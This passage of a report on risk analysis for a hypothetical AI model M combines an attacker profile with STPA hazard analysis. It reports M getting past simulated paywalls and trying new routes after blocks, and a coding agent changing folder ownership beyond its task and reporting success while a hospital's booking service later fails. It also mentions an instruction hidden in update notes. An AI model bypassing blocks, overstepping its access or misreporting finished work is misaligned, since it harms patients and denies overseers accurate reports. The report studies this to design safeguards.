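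On day 21, M's team gives M 200 research tasks in which it meets a simulated paywall. In half of them, the same information is available free elsewhere, and M gets round the paywall in 2 of the 100. In the other half, there is no permitted way to finish, and M gets round it in 14 of the 100. The team then blocks the method M used in those 14 tasks and runs them again. M tries a different method in nine. The team should plan for M to look for a way past a block, whatever causes this behaviour.

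A second objection is that the profile may be out of date as soon as somebody releases a new model. Army analysts can study an enemy formation for years, but Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026. Srinivasan and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another, so its behaviour didn't carry over reliably even between tasks. Newer models didn't follow a clear trend either. An old profile is probably best used as a list of things to test again.

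Existing tools for tracking attackers are also poorly suited to an authorised agent. Catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK begin with an outsider gathering information and getting in, but in Bollinger and colleagues' second profile the institution has invited the agent in. The institution is both the operator and the victim, and there may be no single moment that anyone would call an attack. Calling the model an enemy can also draw attention away from people's decisions. Those decisions mattered at Hugging Face, where the test contained impossible tasks and the agents shared a package store, and in the sepsis experiment, where nobody was in charge of safety.

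Even so, a limited profile seems worthwhile if the team keeps it separate from the profiles of human attackers. Anthropic makes a similar separation in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and leaves out intentional misuse by people. M's team sets its two profiles side by side.

| Item | Extortion group | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Payment from small firms | Not known; M tries to finish its task, sometimes by means nobody allowed |
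| Evidence | 45 closed accounts and interviews with companies that help victims | 200 tests of M; the previous model's records suggest further tests |
| When it is most likely to act | When victims have few staff at work | When a task has no permitted solution |
| What it depends on | Help with working inside several networks at once | Internet access, and any passwords the customer has given it |
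| When to redo the profile | When the group changes its members or tools | With every new version of M, and whenever M gets a new tool |

The fourth row leads to a recommendation that doesn't depend on M's intent. The coding agent should start each task without access to the open internet or the customer's passwords, and the customer should grant only what the task needs. M should also have an easy way to report that a task is impossible.

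This profile covers only M acting alone, so the team would have to test groups of agents separately. The profile also wouldn't reveal the harm to the candidate whom ten employers rejected, because M behaved exactly as each employer wanted. To find that kind of harm, the team would need a method such as hazard analysis, which starts from the loss and doesn't require an enemy.

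## Adding a hazard analysis to the threat map

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, analysts start with a loss and work back to the decisions that could produce it. The loss can occur without anyone intending harm, as when ten employers reject a good candidate.

The method comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT who sees accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. An investigator looking for a broken part would have found none, because every part had worked as designed.

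In Leveson's account, safety depends on controllers that keep a system within limits. A controller can be a person, a piece of software or an organisation. It takes control actions and uses feedback about the results to update its process model, which is Leveson's term for its picture of the situation. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong, as when the anti-theft device could not distinguish a ferry crossing from a theft.

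### The four steps in one example

M's team spends days 22 to 25 on a hazard analysis of the coding agent. The team starts with a plausible failure in which a hospital administrator asks the agent to update the server that holds patients' appointments. At 1 a.m. the update program can't write to a shared folder, so the agent makes that program the folder's owner, which nobody asked it to do. The update succeeds and the agent reports that it has finished. The ownership change has cut off the booking service's access to the folder, but the service keeps running because its files are already open. At 6 a.m. it restarts, can't open the files and stops, and staff can't see the day's appointments for four hours.

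In step 1, analysts list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, without naming causes. The team lists two: patients miss care because a service has stopped, and private records reach people who shouldn't see them. The team then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here the hazard is that a service patients rely on can't reach its files. That state began at 1 a.m. and the loss began at 6 a.m., which left five hours to fix the problem. Leveson and Thomas recommend limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards.

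In step 2, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The table describes M's control structure in words, with a column for missing feedback.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's developer | Sets the agent's default permissions; can stop the agent | The agent's requests and the output it sends back to M | What the agent's programs do on the hospital's server |
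| Hospital administrator | Assigns the task; approves commands; can stop the agent | The agent's report | Which settings the agent changed |
| Coding agent | Installs the update; changes access settings | A message that the update succeeded | Which other services use the folder |

In step 3, analysts take each control action and look for circumstances that would make it unsafe. Leveson and Thomas maintain that there are only four possible types of unsafe control action. Analysts then reverse each unsafe control action they find to produce a requirement.

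| Type | Unsafe change to access settings | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The agent doesn't give the updated service access to files it needs | The agent must check that affected services work before it reports success |
| Taking the action | The agent takes the folder away from the booking service | The agent must not remove a service's access unless the administrator has seen what it affects and approved |
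| Wrong time or order | The agent changes the settings before recording the old ones | The agent must save the old settings first, in a form the administrator can restore |
| Wrong duration | The update program keeps its temporary access for weeks | Temporary access must end when the task does |

Step 4 is to find scenarios that explain how the unsafe actions could come about, or how a safe action could still go wrong. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal structure for this, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. There are four places to look:

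- The decision: the agent can see that the booking service uses the folder, but puts finishing the update first.
- The feedback: nothing tells the agent which services use the folder.
- The route from the controller to the system: the administrator orders the agent to stop, but a program it started keeps running.
- The system itself: the server applies the change to every folder inside the shared one.

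By working through the feedback scenarios, the team also finds a flaw in its first requirement. If the agent had checked the booking service at 1.05 a.m., it would have found the service running normally with its old files open. The team rewrites the requirement so that the agent must restart each affected service at a time the administrator has approved and confirm that the service can open its files.

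### What the threat map would have found

M's team would have learned some of this from IPB. In step 1 the team had already recorded that it couldn't see what the agent's programs did on customers' computers, and in step 2 it had recorded that hospitals had few security staff. Its profile of M showed that the model looks for a way past a block, so an analyst might have guessed that M would change a setting that blocked it.

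But giving the agent only the access its task needs, as the team recommended, wouldn't have prevented the failure, because installing an update can require broad access to the server. The indicators from step 4 also wouldn't have drawn attention to an honest administrator working in one network.

The hazard analysis also has gaps. It wouldn't have revealed that a money launderer limits the extortion group's output, or that a banned group is likely to return through a reseller.

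### What people have found with it

Google had an outage in 2021 that closely resembles the hospital's. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the company's reliability engineers describe a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service if they aren't being used. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service and scheduled a cut. It waited several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage. The engineers have since found that designers often understand feedback less well than control actions.

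Google has also used STPA to find and fix a flaw before it caused an incident. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes an analysis of a system that publishes road closures on Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list instead of with the map. If a closure failed to appear on the map once, the system would treat it as already published and never try again. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours.

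Research on AI agents is newer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent that a generic AI company uses internally. It lists six losses, eight hazards and three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, which is very close to M's, the agent runs commands that go beyond its task. A possible cause is that the agent interprets the task more broadly than the engineer intended. In another unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent too late because approval takes too long or the warning is stuck in a queue.

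Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so their analysis shows that these failures can happen, but not that they do. Using a related method, they found that companies' published rules let a named authority expand a model's internal use early, but don't identify anyone who can reduce it. M's team checks its own rules and finds that only the chief executive, who may be hard to reach at 1 a.m., can restrict the coding agent. It recommends giving the on-call engineer that authority too.

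Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turned hazards into rules that software could enforce. In their example, a user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and a calendar agent reveals it to colleagues while moving a meeting. They adapted STPA by starting with what each person values, such as privacy, and treating its absence as a loss. One resulting rule is that no email may contain details that are private from its recipient. They then used software to check a simplified mathematical model of the system. The software quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

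This result is promising, but it comes from checking a small model rather than testing a working agent. It also depends on somebody labelling private information correctly. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. M's coding agent does thousands of jobs, so its developer could probably write precise requirements for a few dangerous actions, such as changing access settings, but not for everything the agent does.

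Developers don't seem to use STPA much for frontier models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius tried STPA on one scenario and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more, at a much lower cost. However, they teach and promote STPA, as do the Google engineers who supplied much of the other favourable evidence. The evidence is good that STPA finds real design flaws, but weaker that it finds most of them.

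### Effort and weaknesses

The time an analysis takes varies a lot. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that would probably have caused at least four major incidents. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to several AI systems. For one case, on learning algorithms for insulin injection, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. M's team can finish in four days only because it examines one agent and a few control actions, and has help from someone who has done this before.

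Such people are hard to find. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop didn't turn up, and most of those who came didn't go on to analyse their own systems. Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) also expected STPA to need more in-house training than failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists the ways each part could fail.

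The results depend on the control structure. If M's team forgets that the hospital has a second administrator, it won't consider what happens when the two give the agent conflicting instructions. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different structures and find different hazards. The method can't ensure that these choices are correct, but it makes them visible so that a reviewer can challenge them.

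An analysis can also produce more scenarios than anyone can use. Carlucci and colleagues started with about 250, which they found far too detailed, so they had a language model group them into about 30 general types. They warn that the model's help may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) extended this concern by applying STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards included an unlogged request to the model and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

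STPA analysts consider the worst case rather than estimating likelihood, and Leveson argues that probability is unknowable. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank their hazards because they had no data on how often such failures occur. Analysts can still rank losses by severity, and Google's engineers sort fixes by effort and impact. But a chief executive choosing between fixing the access settings and limiting a fraudster will want to know roughly how often each problem would arise.

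M's team uses a test to estimate roughly how often this happens. It gives the agent 200 update tasks in which the update program can't write to a shared folder, and in six of them, or 3 per cent, the agent takes the folder away from another service. The team has already assumed a million tasks a month. If one in 20 is maintenance and one in 100 of those runs into a blocked folder, there are 500 blocked tasks a month, and 15 services lose access. The figure of one in 100 is a guess, so the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower, but even a tenth of the estimate is more than one service a month, which is too often to be a freak accident.

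*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to think that a system that passes it is safe. It also leaves open whether STPA will work well for AI, because developers train a model on examples instead of specifying its behaviour step by step. Only tests can show whether the agent meets M's requirements.

### Versions that include attackers

Leveson and Thomas extend the analysis to security by also asking, in step 4, whether an adversary could cause the problem. In the hospital example, an attacker might hide an instruction in the update's notes telling the agent to open the folder to everyone. The requirement that an administrator approve such changes would help against both this attack and an honest mistake.

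*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes two other versions that make security a larger part of the method. In STPA-Sec, analysts follow similar steps but focus on controlling vulnerabilities instead of avoiding particular threats, because one repair can protect against several attackers. STPA-SafeSec combines safety and security in one framework and links the abstract control structure to real components. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) contrasts STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, a method in which analysts follow flows of information and consider what misusers might do.

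None of these is a good replacement for the threat map. STPA-Sec can show where an attacker could interfere with M's controls, but the extortion group pays for an account and gives the agent instructions as any customer would, so it doesn't need to interfere with anything. Analysts could treat the group as a controller that issues unsafe commands, but they would still need IPB's third and fourth steps to learn what it can afford, where it would get stuck and which signs it would leave.

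### Two analyses, one decision

Touzet and colleagues classify threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with an adversary. By that definition, the two analyses are parts of the same job and can share much of their preparation. Next time, M's developer should start both on day 1, because design changes are cheaper early on. The combined procedure would have five stages:

1. Write one environment statement. The area of influence can also serve as STPA's system boundary, since both cover what the developer can change. The statement should no longer exclude accidents.
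2. Agree on one list of losses, including losses to people who aren't customers.
3. Carry out the two analyses separately, and tell both teams whenever the statement changes.
4. Put the results side by side under each loss, and check every proposed safeguard for new hazards.
5. Give the chief executive one list of recommendations.

The second stage needs some care. Carlucci and colleagues listed losses from the developer's point of view, such as lost revenue, and treated harm to society as a separate level. That kept their analysis manageable, but a release decision also affects patients and job applicants who have no contract with the developer, so M's list starts with their losses.

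| Loss | With a hostile user | Without one | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital service stops | A group attacks a shared supplier | The agent changes access settings during maintenance | Limit flaw-finding to verified users; require approval before the agent removes a service's access |
| Private records get out | The extortion group steals them | Temporary access stays open after a task | Limit unverified users to one network; end temporary access automatically |
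| Good candidates can't get interviews | No known route | Many employers rely on M and it repeats one mistake | Give a regulator figures on how many employers use M |

The third row shows where control is missing. Each employer gets feedback about its own applicants, but nobody sees which candidates every employer has rejected.

The chief executive then has to compare threats that have estimates with hazards that mostly don't. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including aviation and nuclear power, combine fixed safety requirements with estimates of probability. M's team does the same. Saving the old settings takes little effort, so the team makes it a condition of release without estimating how many failures it would prevent. For measures that take a lot of effort, such as having a person approve every command, the team provides whatever estimate it can.

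The head of the abuse team should own the threat map, because that team has the evidence about criminals. A reliability engineer who didn't design the coding agent should own the hazard analysis and have time to talk to customers. A release manager who reports to the chief executive should own the environment statement and the list of losses, so that neither of the other two owners can quietly drop a loss that their own method handles badly.

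### When a safeguard causes accidents

Some safeguards reduce misuse but make accidents more likely. The abuse team wants software to stop all of an unverified user's agents as soon as one of them enters a second network. This would hinder the extortion group, but it would also stop the agents of a contractor who maintains computers for several clinics, perhaps after one had deleted the old version of a program and before it had installed the new one. Carlucci and colleagues include this kind of half-finished operation among their scenarios.

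Suppose the rule would stop 400 users a month, ten of them criminals. If 5 per cent of the other 390 were partway through a system update, the rule would leave about 20 honest customers with that update half-finished. Frequent false alarms could also make staff slower to act on real ones.

The reliability engineer treats "stop the agent" as a control action and goes through the four types of unsafe control action. Failing to stop a thief is unsafe, but so is stopping an update halfway, stopping a thief who has already taken the files, or leaving a clinic's agent suspended all weekend. To avoid all four, the two owners agree that the software should refuse the second connection and immediately block the first agent from copying files out of the network. The agent gets ten minutes to finish or undo its current change before it stops, and a person reviews the case within an hour.

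A criminal could still use those ten minutes to delete files, so the abuse team tests whether it can exploit the delay. The reliability engineer tests whether ten minutes is long enough for ordinary updates.

Teams can look for such conflicts systematically. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes work by Pereira and colleagues that combined STPA with NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to security risk, to automatically detect conflicts between pairs of safety and security measures. M's team has five safeguards against misuse and eight safety requirements, which make only 40 pairs, so two people can check them by hand in an afternoon.

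If no redesign removes a conflict, neither owner should settle it alone, because the abuse team would tend to underrate the broken updates and the reliability engineer might underrate the thefts. The two owners write one page on the expected harm with and without the safeguard, who would suffer it, and how sure they are of each figure. The chief executive decides, and the release manager records which risk the company has accepted and the date it will review the decision.
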